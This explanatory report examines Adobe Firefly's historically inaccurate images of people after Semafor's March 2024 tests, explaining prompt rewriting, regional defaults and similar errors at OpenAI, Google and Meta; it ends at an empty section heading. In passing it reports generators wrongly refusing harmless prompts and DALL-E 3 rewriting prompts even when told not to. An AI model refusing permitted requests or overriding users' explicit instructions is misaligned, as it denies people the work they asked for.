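# Adobe Firefly's historically inaccurate images of people and the Semafor tests of March 2024

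## What Semafor asked Firefly to draw and how Adobe replied

Adobe Firefly generates images from written descriptions. On 13 March 2024 the news site Semafor reported that Firefly had drawn Black soldiers in the German army of the Second World War and Black men and women among America's Founding Fathers. Three weeks earlier, Google had stopped its Gemini chatbot from making images of people after users published very similar pictures. Adobe admitted that Firefly's pictures were wrong, but there is no sign that it disabled any of Firefly's features.

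Developers train an image generator on large collections of captioned pictures so that it can produce the image that best fits a prompt, the user's written description. The generator therefore tends to reproduce stereotypes in the training pictures, often in exaggerated form. The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) cites a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only white figures, nearly all men, while "a person at social services" produced only people who looked non-white. Both prompts are neutral, meaning that they don't mention race, ethnicity or gender. Companies had reason to want neutral prompts to produce more varied people, and both The Verge and Semafor suspected that the historically inaccurate pictures were a side effect of that effort.

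Adobe (2023), the company behind Photoshop, released Firefly as a public beta on 21 March 2023, about a year before Semafor's tests, and planned to build it into Photoshop, Illustrator and its other design programs. Adobe promoted Firefly as legally safe, saying that businesses could publish its images without fear of a copyright claim because the first model was trained on Adobe's own library of licensed stock pictures, openly licensed material and works whose copyright had expired. But according to Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024), Adobe had also used AI-generated images, some of them from competing generators. Adobe (2023) released Firefly Image 2 in October 2023, and it was still the newest version when Semafor ran its tests.

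Google added image generation to Gemini in early February 2024. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reports that on 21 February people on social media began posting its pictures of the Founding Fathers and popes as people of colour. Requests for Nazi-era German soldiers had produced similar results. When The Verge asked for "a US senator from the 1800s", Gemini returned what looked like Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. Google announced on 22 February that it was pausing Gemini's images of people. A day later Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed the company's own tuning of the product, and acknowledged that Gemini had also wrongly refused some harmless prompts. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief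 executive, told staff in a note that the responses were "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR report that Michigan Public (2024) carried.

### The tests

For *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2024), gave Firefly prompts similar to those that had embarrassed Google. When asked for "a picture of German soldiers in 1945", Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany. It also put Black men and women in scenes of the Founding Fathers and of the US constitutional convention of 1787, whose delegates were all white men. When asked for Vikings, it drew Black Vikings.

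In the last prompt, which had no historical subject, Albergotti asked for a comic-book character who was an old white man. Firefly returned four pictures, one of an old white man and the others of a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman.

The comic-book prompt exposed a separate fault, though much of the coverage grouped all of the images under "historical inaccuracy". A prompt for German soldiers in 1945 does not mention race, so the system has to infer from the place and date who was there. Firefly either did not make that inference or something overrode it. The comic-book prompt required no inference because the user had stated the race and sex, yet Firefly got at least one of them wrong in three pictures out of four. One of those three showed a white woman, which matched the stated race but not the stated sex. Fixing one fault would not necessarily fix the other. Software that always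 followed a stated race would not correct the pictures of the 1945 soldiers, since that prompt states none, and a system that handled history well could still draw someone of another race when the user typed "white".

Firefly also resembled Gemini less closely than Semafor's headline suggests. Gemini had refused some requests outright, but Albergotti reported no refusals from Firefly, and the comic-book prompt produced one picture of the man it described.

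The idea for the tests came from Alan Haburchak, a colleague of Albergotti's at Semafor, who had noticed earlier that week that Firefly was producing pictures like Gemini's. Albergotti then found that Adobe's customers had been complaining since May 2023, two months into the beta. One of them was drawing a comic with an elderly white man in it and kept getting a mix of Black, Hispanic, Asian and white characters. Albergotti's own comic-book prompt looks like an attempt to reproduce that complaint, and it succeeded ten months later, after Adobe had released a new model. Gemini could not make images of people until February 2024, months after the complaint, so Adobe had not copied this behavior from Google's launch.

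Another complaint appeared on 25 February, between Google's pause and Semafor's article. In *Firefly historical image generation*, kirks53177081 (2024) told Adobe's user forum that Firefly would not produce a picture of Edgar Allan Poe as a white man, which the user wanted for a media class. Another user explained that Firefly does not reproduce famous people and suggested asking for a Caucasian American male poet born in the 1800s, which "helped a lot". Stating the race worked in this case, at least roughly, though it had mostly failed for the comic-book character.

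The Semafor tests establish that Firefly could produce such pictures on ordinary requests, but they give little indication of how often it did. Albergotti gave no count of prompts or pictures, did not report running any prompt more than once, and quoted only one prompt in full beside its result, the one about German soldiers. For the historical prompts, a reader cannot tell whether every picture in a batch was wrong or one in four. Albergotti's location, also unreported, could have affected the results because Firefly can match the people it draws to where it presumes the user is.

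Repeating the tests would have been worthwhile, because results from these systems vary a good deal. When The Verge asked Gemini for the Founding Fathers at the height of that controversy, it got group portraits of almost exclusively white men, although other people had been getting the notorious pictures of the same subject that week. Google may have been adjusting Gemini by then, so the comparison isn't clean, but one run of one prompt is still weak evidence of what a generator normally does.

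### What other outlets found

Most of the coverage in the following days relied on Albergotti's test, and only a few outlets tried Firefly themselves.

The most specific of these was *Adobe AI Erases White People, Including America's Founders*, from the right-wing site The National Pulse, which gave three prompts with their results. "America's Founding Fathers" produced a picture of a Black woman and a Black man. "European People in the Middle Ages" produced eight Black people in medieval dress. "German soldiers in 1945", which Semafor had also used, produced a picture that the site called equally dubious. This is useful corroboration, because a second user got the same kind of error from the same prompt, and the medieval prompt was new. But the site described only one picture for each prompt, while Firefly seems to have returned four at a time, and a partisan outlet with that headline had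 a strong reason to show the most striking one.

The Decoder's *Firefly follows Google's footsteps in creating AI images that distort historical reality* included a picture its staff made with Firefly 2 from a prompt about the Founding Fathers and the convention of 1787. The article does not describe who appears in the picture, and the rest of it relays Semafor's findings.

Benzinga's *Google's Gemini Is Not Alone* is the only report that suggests otherwise. The financial news site wrote that its own testing had "yielded mixed results". It gave no prompts, pictures or numbers, and it disclosed at the foot of the article that it had produced part of the text with an AI tool. "Mixed" presumably means that some of the pictures were acceptable. That would fit a fault that appears only in some runs, but without the prompts the phrase is very weak evidence.

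Other outlets repeated the story. The Daily Wire ran no Firefly test of its own. Its *Now It's Adobe Firefly* credits both Semafor and the Daily Mail with testing Firefly, and quotes the Daily Mail's summary of the results. That summary lists Vikings, Founding Fathers and German soldiers, and describes Black men and women as "inserted into roles", which is Albergotti's phrase. The Daily Mail may have run tests as well, but the passage reads like a paraphrase of Semafor.

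The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps an online monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the affair, *Adobe Firefly AI Generates Historically Inaccurate and Racially Misleading Images*, lists fifteen articles from 13 to 15 March. Among them are Semafor's original, a Yahoo item with the same headline, two versions from an aggregator with slightly garbled titles, and an Investing.com copy of Benzinga's piece. The monitor classes the affair as an "AI incident", meaning that harm has already occurred. However, an AI system wrote that label, and the OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's contents as its official view. The labels are also inconsistent, since the entry for the New York Post's article records no direct or indirect harm and classes it as "complementary information", while the entries for several near-identical articles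 record harm to communities. The fifteen articles show that the story drew attention, but they add hardly anything to what Semafor and The National Pulse had observed.

### Adobe's statement

Semafor published Albergotti's story without a comment from Adobe, but had added one by early afternoon the same day. Benzinga, which asked Adobe separately, had no reply when it published. Adobe's statement makes four claims, some stronger than others.

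Adobe began its reply by saying that Firefly exists to help people develop creative ideas and "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events." This is a reasonable warning to users, and The Decoder mentioned a similar view, that image generators are not history books and may be imaginative. It is a much weaker excuse, because Firefly drew images for Albergotti's historical prompts, and Albergotti mentioned no warning. Adobe also knew how to block prompts. Its *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* describes blocking hateful terms as one of the first things that developers do.

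Adobe's marketing was also at odds with the defence. Five months earlier, The Decoder's *Adobe introduces the next generation of Firefly image models* had presented Firefly Image 2 as better at photorealistic pictures. On an undated page for schools, Adobe suggests that pupils use Firefly to show what they know about Aztec dwellings in history class, or to picture nineteenth-century chemistry laboratories for a report on Marie Curie. A generator might be reliable for buildings and rooms but not for people, yet a teacher who read that page would be unlikely to conclude that Firefly was not meant for history. The defence also does not cover the comic-book character, who was neither photorealistic nor historical.

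Adobe also said that it trains its models on diverse datasets so that the results are commercially safe and do not perpetuate harmful stereotypes, and that it tests the output to make sure it matches "the reality of the world we live in". Adobe described its aims but did not explain how Firefly came to draw a Black soldier in a German uniform. If "the world we live in" means the present-day world, a diverse group of doctors would pass Adobe's test, but the test might not catch a diverse group of delegates in 1787.

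Adobe acknowledged that the pictures were "inadvertently off base" and attributed this to the nature of generative AI and the amount of data that goes into it, in effect saying that such systems sometimes get things wrong. Google had made a stronger admission in February, when Raghavan called Gemini's pictures "embarrassing and wrong" and traced them to a decision Google had made about its product.

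Adobe also said that its products collect user feedback so that it can identify problems and fix them "through retraining or adjusting filters". Retraining changes the model itself and is slow, while a filter can act on the prompt or the finished picture without changing the model. Adobe did not say which fix these pictures needed, and it gave no date.

Adobe did not announce a pause either. Firefly was still drawing people on 24 March, eleven days after Semafor's article. The forum post *Stop Being so Woke* (2024) reports that the prompt "President George Washington" produced two women and two non-white men that day. Another user replied that Adobe keeps the faces of famous people out of its training data, so the model does not recognize the name and the output is random. That would explain why the images did not look like Washington, but it is less convincing as an explanation for why none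 of the four showed a white man. In April Adobe released the next model, Firefly Image 3, in beta and said people had made more than 7 billion images with Firefly.

Users were still making similar complaints in 2025. In September, abpositive (2025) wrote in *STOP FORCING DIVERSITY INTO RESULTS* that three out of four results showed people of colour even when the prompt asked for white people only, the same proportion that the customer with the comic had reported in May 2023. An experienced forum user who had run into the same problem advised putting the ethnicity early in the prompt. In December, DawnDawn7 (2025) asked for pictures of the 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence in *Generating images of historical people*. A forum moderator, who signs as a volunteer expert rather than an Adobe employee, answered that Firefly "is not trained to be accurate on historical details".

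## How Firefly decided which people to draw

Training explains only part of what Firefly drew. Adobe also passed prompts through software before they reached the image model. This software could refuse a prompt, delete words from it, or steer it towards the population of a particular country. Engineers call changing a prompt at this stage "prompt rewriting". Adobe has described its methods in general terms but has never said which of them produced the Black soldiers in German uniform, so any explanation of those pictures is an inference.

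### Blocked and suppressed words

Adobe's fullest account of how Firefly decided which people to draw is the essay *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI*. The essay is undated, but Adobe says in it that Firefly had become more diverse in "just a few short months", and an Adobe presentation from May 2024 cites it. Adobe therefore probably wrote it in 2023, before Semafor's tests.

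Firefly checks each prompt for hateful or exploitative content before it draws anything. If it finds a blocked word, it displays a message that it can't process the prompt and returns no pictures. It suppresses certain other words, which means it deletes them, notifies the user that it has removed one or more words, and draws from the rest of the prompt. In Adobe's example, "Vanna White dancing", Firefly deletes the name because White, an American television presenter, is famous. It then works from a revised prompt, "a woman dancing".

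Firefly may also have removed the name from the prompt of the user in *Stop Being so Woke* who asked for "President George Washington" and got two women and two non-white men. That would leave only "President", which implies no century and no sex. This explanation and the other user's, that Adobe had kept famous faces out of the training data, could both be true. But the first doesn't fit the user's account perfectly. Firefly should have displayed its notice about removed words, which the user didn't mention. And if Firefly had replaced Washington with "a man", as it replaced White with "a woman", all four pictures should have shown men.

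A later case fits both explanations. In December 2025, DawnDawn7 asked for pictures of all 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence and got none. A request for ten of them by name produced pictures, but most were duplicates, as one would expect if the generator can't distinguish the signers' names.

Name suppression can't explain Semafor's main result, though. "German soldiers in 1945" names no individual, and neither does "America's Founding Fathers".

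### The regional default

When Adobe launched Firefly in March 2023, Alexandru Costin, its vice president for generative AI, said in Popular Science's *Adobe built its Firefly AI art generator to avoid bias* that the company had deliberately designed Firefly to produce people of different ages, genders and ethnicities. "We don't want to carry over the biases ..." he said.

Adobe calls such measures debiasing. For race, Adobe says, this means "assigning values to how race or skin tone are distributed across regions", so that a neutral prompt such as "woman" returns people representative of the user's location. Adobe does not publish these values. It also says that debiasing works by "applying country or cultural specifics to prompts", which strongly suggests that Firefly rewrites prompts.

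An Adobe employee gave customers a shorter explanation in October 2023, in the forum thread *generating incorrect nationalities* (2023). The employee said Firefly used the location in a customer's profile to show people of similar ethnicity, and that naming an ethnicity in the prompt would override this "region default". Costin confirmed the practice at a trade show in January 2024, two months before Semafor's tests. TechRadar's *Adobe Firefly is doing generative AI differently* reports him saying that the models consider "the skin color distribution of people living in your country" and do something similar for gender and age. A system that matched the American population by gender would draw about half of the Founding Fathers as women.

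Adobe later documented the setting in *Firefly API (V3)*, a reference for companies that send prompts to Firefly from their own software. A programmer can fill a field called promptBiasingLocaleCode with a code for a language and a country, such as "en-US" for American English, and "the prompt will be biased" towards content relevant to that region. If the programmer leaves the field empty, Firefly detects the region from the user's profile and the language preferences sent by the user's browser. The default is en-US. Adobe's *Terminology* repeats this rule. Adobe's *Changelog* dates both documents to 18 June 2024, three months after Semafor's article, so they are weak evidence of exactly how Firefly handled location in March, but they are consistent with what Adobe's staff had already said in public.

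The regional default changed clothing and settings as well as skin colour. In *Regional bias in images* (gino349578368ax4, 2024), a thread of complaints from several countries, a customer in Switzerland described asking for stand-up comedians and getting people dressed like cowherds. Office scenes had the Alps in the windows. Customers in Japan kept getting kimonos, and gino349578368ax4 asked for a full theatre in a city and got an empty one in the Andean countryside. A forum volunteer replied that Adobe could have made everyone look the same, mixed people from many places in every picture, or matched the user's region, and that it chose the last. Users could not turn this off. An Adobe employee also complained, in *Bias in human images prompt* (2024), that when used from Singapore, Firefly defaulted to local people and offered no option for a multi-ethnic group.

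These complaints suggest that Firefly applied the user's location even when it didn't suit the scene. Swiss comedians don't usually dress like cowherds, and an American user's location has no bearing on who served in the German army.

### Adding variety

Costin seems to have explained the mechanism in more detail in Unsupervised Learning's *VP of Generative AI at Adobe Alexandru Costin*, a podcast episode from Firefly's 2023 beta. TubeGraph's machine-made summary of the episode describes a "person detector" that checks whether a prompt refers to a person, especially by occupation. If it does, the system distributes skin tones, genders and age groups according to the country the request came from. Without this step, a prompt for a lawyer might produce only older white men. The summary matches what Costin told TechRadar, though machine summaries can garble details.

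The clearest statement from an Adobe engineer came ten weeks after Semafor's article, when Li (2024) presented the slides *Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly* at the Embedded Vision Summit on 23 May. Li listed two measures against bias for the stage at which customers use Firefly: "increasing variety during prompt inference" and "customized debiasing strategies for different regions". Inference means running a finished model to get a result, so Adobe was adding variety when a user submitted a prompt, on top of whatever it did in training. Listing the two measures separately suggests that Adobe wanted variety for its own sake, beyond matching the local population, but the slide is too brief to confirm this.

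Li's slides also show that Adobe compared two image models on the diversity of skin colour, gender and age. Li listed "inaccurate depictions" among the possible harms, but none of the comparisons covers historical accuracy. A model could do very well on all three measures and still draw women at the constitutional convention.

People outside Adobe had already suspected that Firefly rewrote prompts. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch gave the same four prompts to Firefly, Midjourney and Kandinsky, a Russian generator, for *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, an undated article that seems to be from late 2023. Midjourney's presidential candidates were all white American men. Firefly's people were more varied, and AlgorithmWatch inferred that it "seems to automatically rewrite prompts" to vary skin tone and gender, in a way that was "a bit blunt" and sometimes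 comical. This was a guess from only 16 pictures per generator, but Adobe's own description of adding cultural specifics to prompts supports it.

AlgorithmWatch's images of presidential candidates show that the regional default can also fail in a modern scene. Firefly changed the flags and backgrounds to suit users in Spain and Germany, but Spain is a monarchy, and German citizens don't elect their president. Firefly localised the picture without accounting for whether the event could happen there, which is much the same mistake as putting present-day Americans into 1945.

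The method seems to have worked fairly well for neutral prompts about the present. *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?* (2024) compared Firefly with OpenAI's DALL-E and the open model Stable Diffusion, and found that Firefly showed the least bias when prompts had no added descriptions. For those prompts, Firefly drew people of varied ethnicities and a balance of men and women.

There is a plausible explanation for Semafor's soldiers. The prompt contained no blocked word or famous name. "Soldiers" refers to people by occupation, so it would have triggered the person detector. The prompt didn't specify a race, and Firefly evidently didn't treat "German" as an ethnicity that overrides the regional default. If Albergotti was in the United States, the software would then have pushed the prompt towards an American mix of people, and the image model would have drawn them in the requested uniforms.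 Each step matches something Adobe or its staff have described, but Adobe has never confirmed this explanation. It has also never described a step that checks whether a place and a date already imply who was there.

### The mix across four pictures

Firefly usually returned four pictures at once, which allows a rough test of how it chose people. Suppose it picked the ethnicity in each picture independently, from an illustrative population roughly like that of the United States: 60% white, 19% Hispanic, 13% Black and 6% Asian. The chance that all four people are white would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so about 87% of batches would include at least one non-white person. An American who asked for German soldiers would therefore usually see at least one error, even though most of the soldiers would be white.

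Getting exactly one person from each group is much less likely, with a chance of about 2%. Any particular order, such as white, Hispanic, Black, Asian, has a chance of 0.60 × 0.19 × 0.13 × 0.06, or about 0.0009, and there are 24 possible orders. Yet the customer with the comic reported this mix in May 2023, in a complaint quoted by Albergotti that Firefly "insists on" giving "one black, one hispanic, one asian, one white". "Insists" suggests more than one batch, and two such batches would occur by chance only about once in 2,200 tries. When Albergotti asked for an old white man, Firefly drew a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, which has a chance of about 1% if half of each group is male.

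These reports suggest that Firefly may have been designed to spread different groups across the four pictures. That would serve one of the aims in Adobe's essay, "discoverable representation", which meant the ability to see diversity within a reasonable percentage of the results. Someone who looks at only four pictures will see more diversity if each shows a different group. But white people would then make up 25% of the results instead of 60%, which would explain why so many customers complained about three pictures out of four.

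But the evidence for this is weak. Complaints are a selected sample, because people rarely post about an unremarkable batch. So many people use Firefly that a result with a 2% chance would occur constantly, and any exact combination looks improbable once someone has singled it out. Some complaints also don't fit a rule of one person per group. In August 2024 a customer reported in *generating incorrect nationalities* that they had asked for a teenage girl with long blond hair and got four Black girls. In March 2025 sharp_partner0967 (2025) reported in *DEI and Woke crap* that prompts as different as "country singer" and "fairy" always returned two Black men, a white woman and an Asian person. That repetition looks deliberate too, but the next day the same user got almost all women. If Firefly did spread groups across a batch, it did not always do so in the same way.

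### Whether Adobe fixed it

After its statement to Semafor, Adobe does not seem to have announced a fix for historical pictures. Adobe's changelog, with entries up to April 2026, doesn't mention one, although it covers only the version for programmers. In *Building with everyone is just building better*, an undated later account, Adobe reports analysing more than 200,000 images and prompts and improving its training data because early models had reinforced stereotypes about roles such as "CEO" and "doctor", but the account does not discuss history. Adobe did publish an account of how it repaired a different problem. After people complained on social media that "drag queen" often produced nothing, it wrote a special set of test prompts and used it to train the model.

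The best later evidence is a post from September 2024 in *generating incorrect nationalities*, five months after Adobe released Firefly Image 3 in beta. The user tried four historical prompts and described the results:

| Prompt | People in the pictures |
|---|---|
| "medieval knight" | two women of colour, an Asian man, a knight in a helmet |
| "English knight from middle ages" | a Black woman, a white woman, a white man, a knight in a helmet |
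| "American soldier from World War 2" | two women of colour, a male soldier from India |
| "Germanic tribesman" | two women of colour, a man who looked indigenous, a man who looked Germanic |

This is one person's account, without a location or a model version. A forum volunteer objected that Black people lived in medieval Europe and that women served in the Second World War. The objection is fair for the American soldier, since Black American women did serve, but weak for the tribesman, because the prompt asked for a man. If the account is accurate, the fault was still there almost six months after Semafor's article.

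The thread opens with a complaint that only one of four Vikings looked northern European. Copies such as *generating incorrect nationalities* (2024) date the complaint to June 2024, but Adobe's pinned reply is from October 2023, so the complaint must be earlier. A newer copy dates it to 11 May 2023, ten months before Albergotti found the same problem with Vikings. The complaint is not evidence of what Adobe did afterwards.

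Most complaints from 2025 and 2026 concern images of present-day people. In August 2025, itsf999, a white designer in Europe, objected that group pictures showed mostly people of colour (*Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen*, 2025). An Adobe employee answered that Firefly still used the customer's location and suggested writing "Caucasian male". The designer replied that Firefly had refused one prompt that mentioned white skin. In April 2026, defaultgkxdz8mmrrmz, a user in Canada, reported that nine in ten people in Firefly's images were Asian, even after asking it to leave Asian people out (*Your Firefly AI image generator is only generating images of Asian people*, 2026). Forum volunteers have warned that Firefly doesn't understand negation, so that request may have made the problem worse.

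Other customers complained of the opposite. *Results are odd* (2024) is about athletes who all came out white, and in *firefly is incredibly biased to stereotypes*, sedesign (2025) got only men for "business work team". All of these posts are anecdotes. They show that Firefly's choices kept surprising people, but not whether any error became more or less common.

Adobe's standing advice has been to name an ethnicity. This helped with the picture of Edgar Allan Poe, but the customer who wanted a blond teenager reported getting only Black teenagers even after adding "Caucasian". The advice also requires users to know who was present at a historical event, which a school pupil illustrating a history project may not know.

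The regional setting still exists in the newer models. The Letter Two's *Adobe Unveils Firefly 5 With Photorealistic Images and Layered Prompt-Based Editing* (2025) reported that Adobe announced Firefly Image 5 in October 2025, and Adobe describes it to programmers as Firefly's latest model. Adobe's *Migrating to the Image5 Model* lists promptBiasingLocaleCode as an optional field. A sample request in Adobe's *Using the Generate Image API with Image5* sets a similar field to en-US. Neither guide explains what happens when a programmer leaves the field empty. Automatic detection probably continues, but Adobe hasn't confirmed it for this model.

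Image 5 also has a "prompt reasoner", which interprets the prompt quickly by default but can also do so more carefully. Careful interpretation might let Firefly identify who fought for Germany in 1945, but Adobe doesn't claim that it does.

No news outlet or research group appears to have published a rerun of the historical prompts since The National Pulse and Benzinga tried Firefly in March 2024. Anyone rerunning them now would have to check which model made the pictures, because the Firefly app also offers models from other companies, including Google, according to Adobe's *firefly image guide*. A good test could use the programmers' version to send "German soldiers in 1945" a few hundred times with the region set to the United States, and then to Germany. This would show how often the error still occurs and whether the regional default causes it.

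## Diversity prompting at other companies and the dispute over its cause

In diversity prompting, software adds words or instructions to a prompt so that the people in the pictures vary in race, skin tone or gender. OpenAI began doing this in July 2022, before Adobe did, and generators from Google and Meta made historical errors much like Firefly's. Commentators disagreed about whether the technology or the companies' politics caused the errors, and the dispute eventually reached US government policy.

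### Why companies adopted it

Companies wanted to counter the stereotypes that generators learn from web pictures, such as the white male doctor or executive. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) had four generators each draw 50 pictures for every one of 30 prompts, mostly occupations. Two versions of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on web pictures, drew only men for "doctor" and "CEO". They also cite an earlier Bloomberg experiment in which women made up 7% of Stable Diffusion's doctors, although 39% of real doctors were women. Hammad and Sowah didn't measure race, but Albergotti writes that white people are overrepresented in the training data, partly because the internet began and first became popular in the United States.

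A company can try to correct this in the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company's filters for sexual images had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so it loosened the broadest filters for its next model. But changing the training data requires retraining the model, which is much slower than adding a few words to a prompt.

### OpenAI

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make pictures of people from DALL-E 2, its image generator at the time, reflect the diversity of the world's population. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving a race or gender. In its internal tests, users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure reflects only whether users saw variety, not whether the variety suited the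 scene, and OpenAI didn't give the starting rate or explain what the technique did.

Users worked this out within days. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes how Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, typed the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". Similar prompts produced a sign reading "FEMALE" and a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Apparently OpenAI's software had added these words to the end of the prompts, and the generator had drawn them as text. Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated pictures rarely contain coherent text that isn't in the prompt.

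An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the inference, saying that when a prompt was "underspecified", OpenAI told DALL-E 2 to add a race and gender, weighted by the world's population. Adobe's regional default uses the population of the user's country. If OpenAI's software had treated "German soldiers in 1945" as underspecified, weighting by world population would have made most of the soldiers non-white, a larger error than Adobe's method would produce for an American user.

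Zhang's test also means that, eight months before Adobe released Firefly, at least one person at the company knew how crude the technique could be. It doesn't show that Firefly's developers knew of the test or copied the technique.

OpenAI used a language model to rewrite prompts for DALL-E 3, which it released in October 2023. ChatGPT turned the user's request into a longer, more specific prompt, and DALL-E 3 drew a picture from that. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe more varied people when the user hadn't specified them. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes the user wanted empty or gave human features to nonhuman things. OpenAI also acknowledged that its mix of people might not match the population of any actual place.

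OpenAI tested a better version but chose not to launch it. It scored several set-ups on how closely they followed its ideal behaviour, which included changing only the prompts that needed it. A tuned system prompt, the standing instructions given to ChatGPT, scored 64. Having a second language model revise the image prompt raised the score to between 75 and 77. OpenAI launched with the system prompt alone because the second step made the product slower and more complex. The scores are meaningful only within this comparison, but they show that OpenAI accepted some mistakes to keep the product faster and simpler.

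Hammad and Sowah, testing from outside OpenAI, found that DALL-E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of 30 prompts. Women made up 76% of the people it drew for "a scientist" and 73% for "a pilot", compared with about 30% of real scientists and about 6% of real pilots. With 50 pictures per prompt, the margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Hammad and Sowah could also read the prompts after the system rewrote them. "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When they told the system not to modify the prompt, it still substituted a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

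OpenAI's software did change the prompts, but Hammad and Sowah didn't show that the changes caused the whole surplus of women. They had no DALL-E 3 pictures made without rewriting to compare, and by OpenAI's account the early model drew mostly women before anyone tuned it. In contrast, an Australian study they cite got only 30% women when it used DALL-E to draw pharmacists and medical students.

### Google and Meta

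Raghavan gave two causes for Gemini's failure. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, which explains Gemini's images of Black Founding Fathers. Second, Gemini became far more cautious over time than Google intended, which explains its refusals. This second problem has no parallel in Albergotti's Firefly tests.

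Raghavan did not say how Google had done the tuning. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* attributed the errors to software that rewrote users' prompts to add diversity. It also blamed this rewriting for Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white men, which Raghavan's account would attribute to caution. Prompt rewriting is a plausible explanation, given what OpenAI was doing, but Raghavan's post doesn't confirm it.

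On 1 March 2024, a week after Google's pause, Axios's *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported on Imagine, Meta's image generator in Instagram and Facebook messages. A request for a group of popes produced Black popes, and many of its pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group. "A group of people in American colonial times" produced Asian women, and "Professional American football players" produced only women. Imagine in Instagram refused prompts containing certain words, including "Nazi" and "slave", so nobody could use those words to repeat the test with German soldiers. Axios attributed the images to overcorrection for biased training data, but this was its own inference, since Meta did not immediately comment.

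Hammad and Sowah's results for Emu, the model behind Imagine, make the inference less certain. Emu drew 98% of its CEOs and 88% of its doctors as men, which seems inconsistent with a strong push for variety. Perhaps Meta had changed its settings between the two tests, or its software treated some prompts differently. Hammad and Sowah also found that Meta seemed to use the customer's location, much as Adobe did. When asked for a politician, Emu included a Pakistani flag in 86% of the pictures requested from a Pakistani phone number, and it drew Ghanaian flags for a Ghanaian number.

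### The technology or the company

In the Semafor article, Albergotti mainly argued that these errors expose a technical shortcoming "inherent in the architecture that powers generative AI". Designers want variety in some pictures and historical accuracy in others, and the models of the time had trouble distinguishing the two cases. Albergotti expected the problem to shrink as models got better at understanding language. As evidence that the cause was technical, Albergotti cited Firefly, which made the same mistakes as Google's generator even though Adobe had a more traditional corporate structure, no comparable history of employee activism, and different training data.

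Albergotti named Ben Thompson as the opposing voice. Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, had published his argument in late February, before the Firefly tests. At first he had thought that Google was just timid and diversified its pictures for fear of bad press. Gemini's written answers changed his mind. The chatbot refused to help promote meat, to write a brief for fossil fuels, or to say whether Hitler had done more harm than the repeal of an internet regulation. Thompson thought these answers expressed a consistent political outlook, which a timid company would have avoided. He argued that Google's dominance in search had sheltered its staff from challenge until they felt obliged to tell users what to believe. He wanted Google to remove the employees responsible and the managers who had let them "run amok", including Pichai.

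Firefly also produced Black Vikings, which suggests that Google's particular culture wasn't necessary for such pictures. But much of Thompson's case rests on Gemini's written answers, and Firefly can't test that part because it doesn't write essays. Thompson also said that technology companies in general were sensitive to accusations of bias. A broader cultural explanation, that the whole industry feared such accusations, fits Adobe, OpenAI and Meta as well as Google.

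The Firefly tests don't establish Albergotti's position either. Adobe had deliberately diversified the people Firefly drew, as Google had with Gemini. Because the companies shared both this design choice and a technology, comparing them can't show which caused the inaccurate images. Generators without deliberate diversification tend to show too little variety, as Stable Diffusion's all-male doctors suggest. Albergotti partly accepted the role of design, attributing the pictures to designers' efforts to avoid racist stereotypes. The remaining technical argument is that software in early 2024 couldn't reliably detect when added variety was inappropriate. That is plausible, but Raghavan described exceptions that Google had failed to make, without saying they were impossible, and OpenAI had rejected a more accurate set-up because it was slower.

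Poor testing may explain more than either theory. Thompson quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who argued that a request for Vikings was an ordinary use of Gemini and that Google should have predicted the result. The point applies even more strongly to Adobe, because a customer had complained about Firefly's Vikings in May 2023 and Google's embarrassment three weeks earlier had shown which prompts reporters would try.

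Albergotti's contrast between the two companies' training data also needs a qualification. The Semafor article said that Adobe used only stock or licensed images, but Bloomberg revealed a month later that some of the training images were AI-generated. Adobe had never made this clear in its many presentations about Firefly's safer data. The Decoder, summarising Bloomberg's report, put the AI-generated share at about 5% and explained that these images came in through Adobe Stock, the company's picture library. Adobe replied that AI-generated images were a "very small subset" of those submitted to the library and that it moderated every submission, according to Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training*. Adobe Stock held hundreds of millions of images, so if Firefly's training set was anywhere near that size, 5% would be millions.

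Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, told Bloomberg that training on Midjourney images probably didn't make Firefly any less safe for commercial use but did undermine the idea that it was unique, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024). This matters little to the dispute over the cause. Firefly's data was less independent of its rivals than Albergotti supposed, but about 95% of it still came from elsewhere. Midjourney, the rival named in the reports, produced only white men when AlgorithmWatch prompted it for presidential candidates, so its images are an unlikely source of Black Vikings.

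### Congress and the executive order

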